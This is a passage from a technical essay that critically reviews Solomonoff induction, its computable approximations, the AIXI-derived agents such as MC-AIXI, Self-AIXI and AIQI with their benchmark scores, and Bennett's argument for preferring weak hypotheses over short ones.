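Critics of Solomonoff induction have long made two complaints, and its defenders have a standard reply to each. One complaint is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and the reply is that the differences disappear with enough data. The other is that the prior is uncomputable, and the reply is that we can approximate it. Neth argues that a defender can't give both replies at once. The argument has five steps:

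1. Any two Solomonoff priors eventually agree. Each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so they assign probability zero to the same events. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate.
2. An approximation that people can use has to be a computable probability distribution.
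3. By Putnam's argument, every computable distribution gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence.
4. Different approximations can rule out different sequences, so one may give positive probability to a sequence that another has ruled out.
5. The theorem in the first step then no longer applies, and nothing guarantees that the two approximations will ever agree.

The guarantee of agreement therefore belongs to priors that nobody can use, and the priors that people can use don't have it.

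Neth strengthens the last step with a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018). If one distribution gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under another, then the first also gives positive probability to polarization, in which the largest difference between their probabilities grows to 1 as both are updated on the same data.

Laplace's rule and its patched version polarize in this way. Suppose the data are 0101010101. Laplace's rule gave these ten bits a probability of 1/2,772, while the alternating hypothesis gave them a probability of 1, so the patched predictor now gives the alternating hypothesis a probability of 99.96%. Laplace's rule gives probability zero to the alternation continuing forever, so the two predictors already disagree almost completely about this event, and more alternating data increases the disagreement. As long as the alternation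 continues, the patched predictor is nearly certain of the next bit, while Laplace's rule stays close to 50%. Before any data, the patched predictor gave a probability of one half to the alternation continuing forever, and so to this lasting disagreement.

When program length is capped, a difference in language can have the same effect. In Neth's Python example, a cap of 200 bits keeps the 160-bit program for "all zeros" and drops the 392-bit one for "ten zeros, then ones", assuming these are the only programs for the two hypotheses. The dialect with the one-character command Z keeps both. Without a cap, the difference between the languages is a fixed number of bits, which data can overcome, but a dropped program has zero weight, and no amount of data can restore it while the cap stays in place.

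A defender could restore convergence by requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events. But Neth points out that they would then all rule out some computable sequence before seeing any data, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. A defender could also say that a person's real prior is the uncomputable one and the computable numbers are only a tool for reporting it. Neth accepts that this would avoid the problem if anyone could adopt an uncomputable prior, but doubts that a physical agent can, because it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. This question doesn't arise when interpreting an experiment, because the score measures the program that was run.

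The dilemma removes the guarantee that two approximations will come to agree, but they may still agree in a given test. If both give the true source positive weight, both will converge to it on data from that source. So when two approximations agree in an experiment, it is probably because both include the true source among their hypotheses, not because of the general convergence theorem.

### Almost anything counts as an approximation

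Sterkenburg raises a more basic problem, which is that the word "approximation" does not exclude any computable predictor. Every computable predictor is an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference machine and finite bounds.

A reference machine can give Laplace's rule the one-bit code 0 and put a thousand 1s in front of the code for every other predictor. The machine is universal because it can still run everything, so it defines a Solomonoff prior as legitimate as any other. A cap of 1,000 bits on code length leaves Laplace's rule as the only predictor in the finite-bound approximation, even though the approximation converges to the ideal as the cap rises. The same construction works for a program that predicts 0 forever.

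Sterkenburg uses this to argue against the idea that machine learning is on a path towards Solomonoff's ideal, since we could describe any methods the field had produced as a stage on that path. Experiments face the same difficulty. If a program does well and its author calls it an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the result gives the theory little support, because the label would also have fitted a program that did the opposite. The claim becomes testable only if the experimenter fixes the reference machine and the caps before the run, and the run then tests that particular combination.

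Once the machine is fixed, we can say which of two predictors is closer to the ideal. A predictor's average loss on data from the mixture equals the mixture's own average loss plus the gap that Li and Teng define. The mixture's own loss is the same for every predictor being compared, so the predictor with the lower average loss has the smaller gap, even though nobody can compute either gap. An experimenter could get suitable data by feeding random bits to the machine, except that some runs stall and a time limit has to end them. The comparison holds only relative to the chosen machine, and it leaves open Sterkenburg's question of why anyone should prefer that machine.

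### An ideal to aim at

Solomonoff himself replied that his method can be a gold standard for the methods people do run. This reply doesn't require that any approximation keep the ideal's guarantees. Sterkenburg compares it with ideal epistemology, which studies norms of rationality that no reasoner with limited powers could satisfy but that people might still try to approach. For example, it is reasonable to say that a person with slightly inconsistent beliefs should make them more consistent, even if they can't make them perfectly consistent.

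Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison helps. There are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors, and the theory doesn't specify which one to approach or which approximations are better in the short run. No computable approximation, however large its bounds, has the property that sets these predictors apart, which is convergence on every computable source. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Adding that the hypotheses should be weighted by simplicity doesn't make the advice more specific, because every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length.

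The theory does give some practical guidance about how many hypotheses to include. With equal weights, doubling the number of predictors in a mixture raises its regret bound by only one bit. A programmer who is unsure whether to include another thousand hypotheses therefore knows that they will do little harm to prediction, however much computing time they take. This is useful to know, but it holds for mixtures in general and doesn't depend on programs or Turing machines.

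Solomonoff induction, the gold standard, also has flaws. Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, and Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that a Solomonoff predictor can fail to converge to 50% on a sequence that passes every computable test for fair coin tosses. Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) extends this result to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition, and presents it as a further problem for the gold standard. The exceptions have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the error bounds and nobody should expect to see one in an experiment.

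### Exact guarantees for fewer sources

A more practical response is to compute a mixture over a smaller class of predictors exactly, instead of approximating the mixture over all programs. The regret bound for mixtures then applies in full against every predictor in that class.

Laplace's rule is itself such a mixture. It averages over all possible biases of a coin, giving them equal prior weight, and after $n$ bits its regret against the best single bias is at most $\log_2(n+1)$, or about 10 bits when $n$ is 1,000. Over 1,000 bits of the sequence 010101…, the best bias is 50%, which has a loss of 1,000 bits, and Laplace's rule loses about 5 more. The guarantee therefore holds even on the sequence that Putnam's construction produces to defeat the rule, but it is of little use there because no single bias predicts an alternating sequence better than chance.

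According to Sterkenburg, Carnap answered Putnam that he wanted to consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. One symbol of memory is enough to learn 010101…, but no fixed amount of memory is enough to learn a law such as Putnam's "the prime-numbered positions are red". Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could discover it. Context tree weighting, the predictor inside Veness and colleagues' agent, is an exact mixture over models with limited memory, and anyone who uses such a mixture has to defend the choice of that class of models.

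Complexity theorists have studied a much larger class, all sources with short and fast programs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a theorem for sources with a program of $s$ bits that runs within a known time limit. Under one assumption, a randomized algorithm can predict such a source in time polynomial in the quantities involved. Its predicted distribution for the next block of data is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, except at a fraction $\delta$ of positions.

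Conditioning on the entire past, as Solomonoff's method does, could take time exponential in $s$. The algorithm avoids this by conditioning only on a short recent stretch and giving the older data to the candidate programs as extra input.

The efficient approximation has a known data bound far above what the uncomputable method needs. The uncomputable method needs a number of blocks proportional to $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, while the bound for the efficient one, for single-bit blocks, is roughly proportional to $s/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$. With $s = 100$ and both error rates at 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is a hundred thousand blocks for the uncomputable method and ten trillion for the efficient one. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

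The larger obstacle is the assumption that an efficient program can tell strings with short, fast programs from strings that have no comparably short program, however slow. If that were true, there would be no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) partly avoids this obstacle. Its method only needs to draw approximate samples from a time-limited universal distribution, whereas being able to compute the probabilities in such a distribution efficiently is roughly equivalent to one-way functions not existing.

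Encryption therefore gives a practical counterpart to Putnam's sequence. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long stream of bits. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell the stream from coin tosses, so no method that runs in a reasonable time can predict it better than chance. The cipher's code and key together might take a few thousand bits, so exact Solomonoff induction would lose at most about that many bits in total and predict the rest of the stream almost perfectly. A practical method's failure on this stream is thus not evidence against Solomonoff induction.

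## Agents built from AIXI and run on small tasks

In 2011, Veness, Ng and colleagues published the first agent derived from AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. They named it MC-AIXI after its Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples instead of a full calculation. The agent uses an exact mixture over limited-memory hypotheses instead of AIXI's mixture over all programs, a sampled search instead of exhaustive planning, and random actions instead of the exploration that AIXI would derive from its own planning. With each substitution, some of what theorists had proved about AIXI no longer applies to the agent.

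### Learning with limited memory

The learning part is context tree weighting, a prediction method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the preceding bits to use when predicting the next one. In one tree, for example, the next bit might have a 10% chance of being 1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the chance would also depend on the bit before it, and would be 30% if that bit was 1 and 50% if it was 0.

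The method estimates these percentages from the data. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, the estimated probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{b + \frac12}{a + b + 1}$$

which differs from Laplace's rule only in adding 1/2 to each count instead of 1. A tree that takes five bits to write down gets a prior weight of $2^{-5}$, so the prior favors short descriptions, as Solomonoff's does, but in a far weaker language.

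The number of trees grows so fast with the maximum depth $D$ that listing them is hopeless. Context tree weighting gets the exact sum over all of them anyway, with work proportional to $D$ for each new bit, from the recursion

$$P_w(n) = \tfrac12\,P_e(n) + \tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1)$$

Here $P_e(n)$ is the probability that the counting estimate gives to all the bits seen in context $n$, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the same context extended one bit further into the past. The formula gives half of the weight to looking no further back and half to looking at least one more bit back. At the maximum depth, it uses only the counting estimate.

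With only one bit of memory, this method can learn the alternating pattern that Laplace's rule misses. Suppose the data are 01010101010, with the first bit serving only as context. Without memory, the counting estimate gives the other ten bits a probability of about 0.00024. With one bit of memory, it gives them about 0.061. The tree with memory therefore now has 99.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives the next bit a 91.5% chance of being a 1.

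MC-AIXI encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits. It uses its own actions as context but doesn't predict them, and it keeps a separate mixture for each bit of the observation and reward. Veness and colleagues point out that its formula for the best action has the same form as AIXI's, with trees in place of programs.

Because the sum is exact, the error bound for mixtures still holds. If the environment responds to a fixed number of recent steps according to fixed rules, and the trees are deep enough, the total squared error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps. The guarantee no longer covers every computable environment. The agent's memory can also be short. In a small version of the video game Pac-Man, the trees looked back 96 bits, but each step took 26 bits to record, so the agent remembered fewer than four steps.

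### Planning from samples

On a 4×4 grid, one of the test tasks, exhaustive planning 12 steps ahead would mean weighing about 69 billion futures. MC-AIXI typically simulated 500 of them per move while it was learning. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from Go programs, which builds up a tree of the futures it has tried. In each simulation, the search picks the action $a$ after history $h$ that maximizes

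$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in earlier simulations that took this action, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of steps left, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first term favors actions that have done well and the second favors those the search has rarely tried, with $C$ setting the balance. On reaching a future that is not yet in the tree, the search plays random actions up to the horizon and then updates its averages.

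With a suitable $C$, the estimates converge to the values that exhaustive planning would give under the same model as the number of simulations goes to infinity. This guarantee does not bound the error of a search that stops after 500 simulations.

### Exploring at random

AIXI explores when the expected reward from what it would learn exceeds the reward it would give up now. MC-AIXI plans only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so it leaves out any benefit that arrives later. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random some of the time while learning. In poker, the chance of a random action started at 99% and fell to about 36% after 10,000 steps. Random actions work well enough in practice, but they don't follow AIXI's own rule for when to explore.

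A weaker form of the optimality claim holds for a Bayesian planner in a countable class of environments with limited memory, fixed rules and no irreversible mistakes. The planner's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifespan grows. Veness and colleagues use this result to support the same claim for MC-AIXI, but admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the counting estimate amounts to mixing over uncountably many models. They suggest that a mixture over a fine grid of probabilities would behave similarly. A more serious difference is that the theorem assumes an agent that plans to the end of its life, which MC-AIXI does not do.

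### The scores from 2011

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks and on Pac-Man. Three of the small tasks were mazes or grids, two involved choosing a door while avoiding the one with a tiger behind it, and three were games: tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. At various points during learning, they switched off random exploration and averaged the reward over the next 5,000 steps.

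The table gives the resources MC-AIXI needed for optimal or nearly optimal play and its average reward per step. The last column gives the reward with a simpler planner that used the same experience and number of simulations.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward, tree search | Reward, one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
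| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the second player can average at most 1/18 of a chip per round, or about 0.056, against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. MC-AIXI needed five million rounds to reach an average of 0.06, which matches the optimum to two decimals. However, this score is imprecise. The agent wins or loses at least one chip every round, so its average over a single evaluation of 5,000 rounds has a standard error of at least 0.014, a quarter of the optimum. An agent whose true average was 0.04 could easily have scored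 the same.

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two other algorithms that learn from recent history. U-Tree grows a memory tree by statistical tests, and Active-LZ builds on Lempel-Ziv compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on all eight tasks, though Active-LZ could not run on tic-tac-toe in reasonable time. U-Tree had no public reference implementation, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own, tuned it for each task, and completed 50,000 training steps in two days. They attribute MC-AIXI's faster learning partly to its prior, which favors small trees, but they report no run with a different prior, so the experiment doesn't show how much the preference for short descriptions contributed.

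These results also provide little evidence about the universal mixture at the center of AIXI. Trees with a fixed memory achieved near-optimal scores, so the tasks didn't require anything more general. Veness and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

Pac-Man was a harder test. The maze has about $10^{60}$ possible states, nobody knows the best possible score, and the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It scored higher with more experience and more search. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its memory covered fewer than four moves, which may partly explain this.

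### Taking out the planner

The last column of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it matters. The one-step planner tries each possible first action many times, follows it with random actions up to the horizon, and picks the first action with the best average result. Because the later actions are random, these averages don't account for choosing good actions from the second step on.

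The Extended Tiger problem shows why this can fail. One door hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100, and the other hides gold, with a reward of 30. The agent starts seated and must stand up before it can open a door, but it can usefully listen for the tiger only while seated. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time.

After hearing the tiger behind the same door twice, the agent should be about 97% sure where it is. Opening the other door then has an expected reward of $0.97 \times 30 - 0.03 \times 100$, or about 26. But the one-step planner estimates the value of standing up from the rewards that random actions would earn afterwards. A random door is as likely to hide the tiger as the gold, so opening one earns −35 on average, however sure the agent is about the tiger. The planner therefore gives standing up a very low value. Its score of −0.97 is very close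 to the −1 per step that an agent would get by sitting and listening forever. In the ordinary Tiger task, opening the door is the first action, so the one-step planner accounts for its value directly and scores 1.11, against the full planner's 1.12.

On six of the eight tasks, the two planners scored within 0.03 of each other. Veness and colleagues believe this results from their "modest set of test domains", in which learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. That is probably right, but good scores on those six tasks can't count as evidence for AIXI's look-ahead, since an agent without it did about as well. Only Extended Tiger clearly needed planning more than one step ahead, and that need is hardly specific to AIXI.

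### AIXI's variants in gridworlds

The next substantial experiments compared AIXI with agents designed to fix its faults, in particular its failure to explore enough. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, presented a JavaScript program that runs such agents in a web browser. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), used it to compare AIXI with these variants:

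- knowledge-seeking agents, which collect information instead of external reward
- Thompson sampling, which acts for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true
- an MDL agent, which acts on the simplest probable hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out.

Most runs used a 10×10 grid with walls and a single dispenser, which gave the agent 100 points with 75% probability on each step it spent there. The agent lost 1 point for moving over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. It could see only whether the tiles next to it were walls. Each result is an average over 50 runs, normally with a planning horizon of six steps and 600 samples.

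The true environment was among the agents' hypotheses by construction. One model class had 100 hypotheses, one for each tile where the dispenser might be, and the agent knew everything else in advance, including the maze and the payout rate. A uniform mixture over 100 hypotheses loses at most $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, to the true one, so there was little to learn. The second class treated each tile separately, which let the agent learn the walls and payout rates too, but its designers had still built it for this type of grid. Listing every possible maze was infeasible, since there are about 70 billion 6×6 grids with even two types of tile. The experiments therefore tested how agents explore and plan after a programmer has supplied the right kind of hypothesis, not whether they could find it among all programs.

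The two reports differ on which class suits AIXI better. Aslanides and colleagues found that AIXI earned significantly more with the second class, and explained that an agent with more to learn explores more and is less likely to get stuck. In the earlier thesis, AIXI earned less with the second class, reportedly because it kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the results were known, and the same theory could have explained either outcome. The results suggest that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the model class, even when both classes can represent the truth.

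The results for knowledge-seeking agents are clearer. The Shannon agent gets a reward of $-\log \xi(e)$ for an observation $e$, which is higher when its mixture $\xi$ gave $e$ a lower probability, so it seeks surprise. The Kullback-Leibler agent gets a reward equal to the drop in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. In a deterministic world the two behave similarly, because anything surprising also rules out hypotheses. They behave differently when a tile shows random symbols, which stay surprising but don't reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. In Aslanides's demonstration, the Shannon agent got stuck on the noise while the Kullback-Leibler agent went on to explore the grid.

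Theorists had predicted the attraction to noise before anyone ran these agents, so the experiment illustrated a known weakness. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) have since given an exact result for one simple environment, in which an alarm will either ring after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display of partly random symbols. For any fixed discount rate, the policies that maximize the Shannon reward are exactly those that never inspect. Viteri and colleagues also prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, the total undiscounted information gain rises whenever exploration strictly improves by their definition. This supports rewarding information instead of surprise, although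 other ways of adding up or measuring information gain can still favor policies that learn less than they could.

Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI on the grid, even though it is guaranteed to converge to optimal value and AIXI is not. An agent that samples the hypothesis "the dispenser is on this tile" searches slowly because it walks to that tile and waits. It also has trouble if the tile is more than six steps away, because no reward then falls within the planner's horizon. Even on an open 10×10 grid, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner. In the thesis, none of 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a longer horizon and the same computing time per move, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with 100. The guarantee doesn't limit how long convergence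 takes, so it is little help in choosing an agent for a short task.

The MDL agent beat AIXI on a grid where the dispenser always gave a reward. This result doesn't test a preference for short descriptions, because the hypotheses differed only in the dispenser's location and their programs were practically the same length. Aslanides and colleagues instead ranked the hypotheses by tile number, counting row by row from the starting corner. The hypotheses ranked as simplest were therefore mostly the nearest ones, and the agent did well by checking nearby tiles first. AIXI had a uniform prior in this test and moved deeper into the maze before it had finished searching near the start. The MDL agent would presumably have done badly with a prior that favored distant tiles. In the thesis, the MDL agent failed on a class of random environments, where a dispenser that hasn't given a reward yet may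 still do so.

### Searching through programs

None of these agents searches through programs in a general-purpose language, which would be closer to Solomonoff's definition. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs all such programs in parallel and gives each program $p$ of length $|p|$ a share $2^{-|p|}$ of the computing time, until one of them solves the problem. Finding a 20-bit solution that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps in total, and finding a 40-bit solution with the same running time takes about $10^{15}$. According to Veness and colleagues, methods of this kind are impractical in general, but Jürgen Schmidhuber and others applied them successfully in some cases from 1997 onwards, and brute-force universal learning is feasible in tiny domains. Success depends on the solution being short in the language the experimenter chose. Levin search also stops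 at the first program that works, so a successful search doesn't test Solomonoff's averaging over programs.

AIXItl chooses actions by brute force. On each step it runs every program within its limits on length and running time, and follows the one for which it can prove the highest reward. With a length limit of 100 bits, that means running about $10^{30}$ programs per step. *From AGI to ASI* notes that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing time, but this guarantee is of little use when each step requires so much computation. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) proposed sampling models from a class that can express any computation, instead of enumerating them.

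### Agents that predict themselves

More recent work tries to avoid the computation that planning requires. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps a mixture over policies as well as one over environments. It updates the mixture over policies on its own past actions, and so learns to predict what it will do. At each step it picks the action that would earn the most reward if it then behaved as predicted. Like the planner that failed on Extended Tiger, it looks one step ahead, but it simulates the future using its own learned behavior instead of random actions.

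To test the idea, Catt and colleagues took the 2011 agent, kept its tree search, and replaced the random actions at the end of each simulation with actions that context tree weighting predicted the agent would take. Veness and colleagues had already tried nearly the same change in preliminary experiments and found that it helped. The newer test used five of the 2011 tasks, with one run of 10,000 steps on each. These are the average rewards over the last 2,000 steps:

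| Task | MC-AIXI | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count this as three wins and two draws. A single run per task can't show how much of any difference is due to chance, though the first three gaps are large.

The baseline was weaker than the 2011 agent. In the new test, the chance of a random action began at 20% and was multiplied by 0.999 on each step, giving about 200 random actions over the whole run. The 2011 settings for the 4×4 grid would have produced about 5,700 over the same number of steps. The baseline's average reward of zero on that grid suggests that it got stuck and explored too little to get out. Self-prediction did well under the same schedule, so it seems to help when exploration is scarce. Catt and colleagues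 acknowledge that the original agent also reaches optimal performance with more data and computing time.

The poker scores can't be on the 2011 scale, where the best possible average is 0.056. One possible explanation is that the 2011 agent adds a constant to all rewards to keep them from being negative, and that nobody subtracted it afterwards. If the constant was 2, the two scores would be −0.02 and −0.07, both below the optimal average.

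The theory behind Self-AIXI has also needed correction. The original proof that it converges to AIXI assumed that the agent's own policy was among the policies it considered, and that its behavior met a further condition, which Catt and colleagues only conjectured. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) pointed out that nobody had constructed a class of policies with the first property, and constructed one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) then proved that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, by constructing a reference machine and a computable environment for which an agent with any fixed planning depth falls short. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved without the conjectured condition that a version that keeps taking occasional random actions comes close to optimal value in the limit.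 Their theorem depends partly on this forced exploration, which began in MC-AIXI as a practical shortcut.

Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. For each available action, it predicts the total reward over the next several steps directly from its history, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. If its hypotheses include the true distribution of those totals, it too comes close to optimal value in the limit.

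Kim and Lee tested AIQI, with context tree weighting as the predictor, against MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time on all three tasks. This is fair evidence about efficiency, since AIQI does no planning and takes far less time per move, but it doesn't show that AIQI would play better if both agents had ample resources. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI after 10,000 steps, while AIQI ran for 100,000. On the grid they also cut MC-AIXI to 40 simulations per move. In 2011, MC-AIXI needed 25,000 steps and 500 simulations per move to play the grid task nearly optimally, and five million rounds for Kuhn poker.

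## A controlled comparison: the weakest hypothesis against the shortest

None of the experiments with AIXI-like agents isolated the effect of a preference for short descriptions. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, compared this preference directly with a rival. A small program learned binary arithmetic from examples. From the hypotheses that fit the examples, it picked both the shortest and the "weakest", which is roughly the one that rules out the least. The weakest hypothesis generalized more often. The paper also contains a theorem that no measure can beat weakness if all tasks are equally likely, and Bennett presents the experiment as support for the theory.

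### How to measure weakness

The hypotheses are statements in a small formal language. Its vocabulary is a finite list of basic facts, and a statement is any set of these facts that can all be true together. A statement's completions are all the statements that contain its facts, including the statement itself. The set of these completions is the statement's extension, and the number of completions is its weakness.

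Suppose the vocabulary has five facts about a box: it contains a ball, a cube, a coin or a key (one fact for each), and it is empty. The statement "empty" rules out the other four facts, so its only completion is itself and its weakness is 1. The statement "ball and cube" has four completions, because we can add the coin, the key, both or neither, so its weakness is 4. Description length here is the number of facts in the statement, so "empty" is shorter but also stronger. Bennett's own example of a simple statement that isn't weak is "all things are blue crabs".

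A task consists of some inputs, which are incomplete descriptions of the world, and a set of correct outputs, which are completions of those inputs. A hypothesis $h$ is correct for the task if

$$E_I \cap E_h = O$$

where $E_I$ is the set of all completions of the inputs, $E_h$ is the extension of the hypothesis and $O$ is the set of correct outputs. The hypothesis has to permit every correct output and no incorrect one.

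The learner sees a child task, which contains only some of the inputs and correct outputs of a larger parent task. It picks a hypothesis that is correct for the child, and it has generalized if the hypothesis is also correct for the parent.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that tasks are uniformly distributed, so that every task the language can express is equally likely. It then says that picking the weakest hypothesis that is correct for the child gives the highest probability of being correct for the parent. In the proof, this probability is

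$$\frac{2^{|\overline{E_I} \cap E_h|}}{2^{|\overline{E_I}|}}$$

where $\overline{E_I}$ is the set of statements that aren't completions of the child's inputs. The idea is that a parent can add any of these statements to the correct outputs. A weaker hypothesis permits more of them, so the numerator is larger.

Bennett also argues, correctly, that the shortest correct hypothesis need not be the weakest, but the example in the proof doesn't fit the paper's definitions. The example lists six statements as the whole language. If some facts can all be true together, so can any subset of them, so the language must include the subsets too. When it does, the statement meant to be stronger has 112 completions and the one meant to be weaker has 77.

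A smaller example does work. Let the language consist of {r, p, q}, {s, p}, {s, q}, {p, q, x, y, z} and all their subsets. The inputs are {r, p, q} and {s}, and the only correct output is {r, p, q}. Both {r} and {p, q} are correct hypotheses. The shortest correct hypothesis is {r}, with four completions, and the weakest is {p, q}, with nine.

### Counting the parents

The numerator in the proof counts the sets of new outputs that lie inside the hypothesis's extension, which is a test of inclusion. The paper's own definition requires an exact match, so a hypothesis that includes all the correct outputs fails it if it also permits some wrong ones.

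A language with two facts, "ball" and "cube", is small enough to check by hand. It has four statements: "ball", "cube", "ball and cube", and the empty statement. In this example, the child task has a single input, "ball", and a single correct output, "ball and cube". Two hypotheses are correct for it, "cube", with a weakness of 2, and "ball and cube", with a weakness of 1. The formula gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

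A parent needs at least one more input, and the definition doesn't allow the inputs to include every statement in the language. That leaves six possible sets of inputs:

| Inputs added to "ball" | Outputs that "cube" permits | Outputs that "ball and cube" permits |
|---|---|---|
| cube | cube; ball and cube | ball and cube |
| ball and cube | ball and cube | ball and cube |
| cube; ball and cube | cube; ball and cube | ball and cube |
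| empty statement | cube; ball and cube | ball and cube |
| empty statement; cube | cube; ball and cube | ball and cube |
| empty statement; ball and cube | cube; ball and cube | ball and cube |

In each row, a hypothesis is correct for only one parent, the one whose correct outputs are exactly those the hypothesis permits. So each hypothesis is correct for six of the 34 possible parents, and both have the same 6/34 chance of generalizing.

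The same argument works in any language of this kind. Once we fix the parent's inputs, a hypothesis permits exactly one set of outputs, and it is correct only if those are the parent's correct outputs. If the language has $N$ statements and the child has $n$ inputs, every hypothesis that is correct for the child is correct for exactly $2^{N-n} - 2$ parents. This number doesn't depend on the hypothesis's weakness or description length, so with uniformly distributed tasks and exact matching, it makes no difference whether the learner chooses the weakest hypothesis or the shortest.

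It does make a difference under other definitions of success. If a hypothesis only has to permit all the correct outputs, "cube" succeeds on 11 parents and "ball and cube" on 6. If it only has to avoid permitting wrong outputs, "cube" succeeds on 18 and "ball and cube" on all 34. Weakness helps with the first requirement and hurts with the second, and the exact-match definition includes both.

The paper's separate proof that weakness is necessary has a similar gap. It correctly shows that a hypothesis with fewer completions than there are correct outputs can't match them, but a hypothesis with many completions can also fail, by permitting incorrect outputs.

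The "no free lunch" theorem, a well-known result in machine learning, would lead us to expect a tie. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) explains that, under this theorem, all learning algorithms do no better than random guessing when we average uniformly over every function they might have to learn. A preference for simple hypotheses gains nothing under that average, and it would be surprising if a preference for weak ones did.

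### The revised proof

Later versions of the theory keep the exact-match definition. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) requires the correct outputs to be "exactly" the completions that the inputs share with the policy, the later name for a hypothesis. The doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) does change the proof. It credits Nora Belrose with pointing out that the original proof miscounted the tasks, which it calls "a significant error" that has now been corrected.

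The corrected proof treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, and counts only non-equivalent parents. In the example above, "cube" is correct for parents with two different sets of outputs, and "ball and cube" is correct for parents with only one, so the ratio is again 2 to 1, matching the formula.

But equivalent tasks in this sense aren't interchangeable for the learner. Six parents have "ball and cube" as their only correct output. The hypothesis "cube" is correct for just one of them, the one in the table's second row, because in the others it also permits the wrong output "cube". Counting the six as one task gives "cube" full credit for a group in which it usually fails. It also replaces a uniform distribution over tasks with a uniform distribution over sets of outputs. Even under this new assumption, if we draw a set of outputs at random and then draw one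 of the parents that have it, the odds in favor of "cube" are 7 to 6, well below 2 to 1.

The assumption that tasks are uniformly distributed is stronger than it looks. If every set of correct outputs is equally likely, the examples a learner has seen carry no information about which outputs are correct for other inputs. The justification given in the thesis is that any other distribution would be an unnecessary assumption.

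### Sixteen strings

None of this shows that weakness is a bad guide in practice, since real tasks aren't uniformly distributed. The experiment could still show that weak hypotheses do better on problems people care about.

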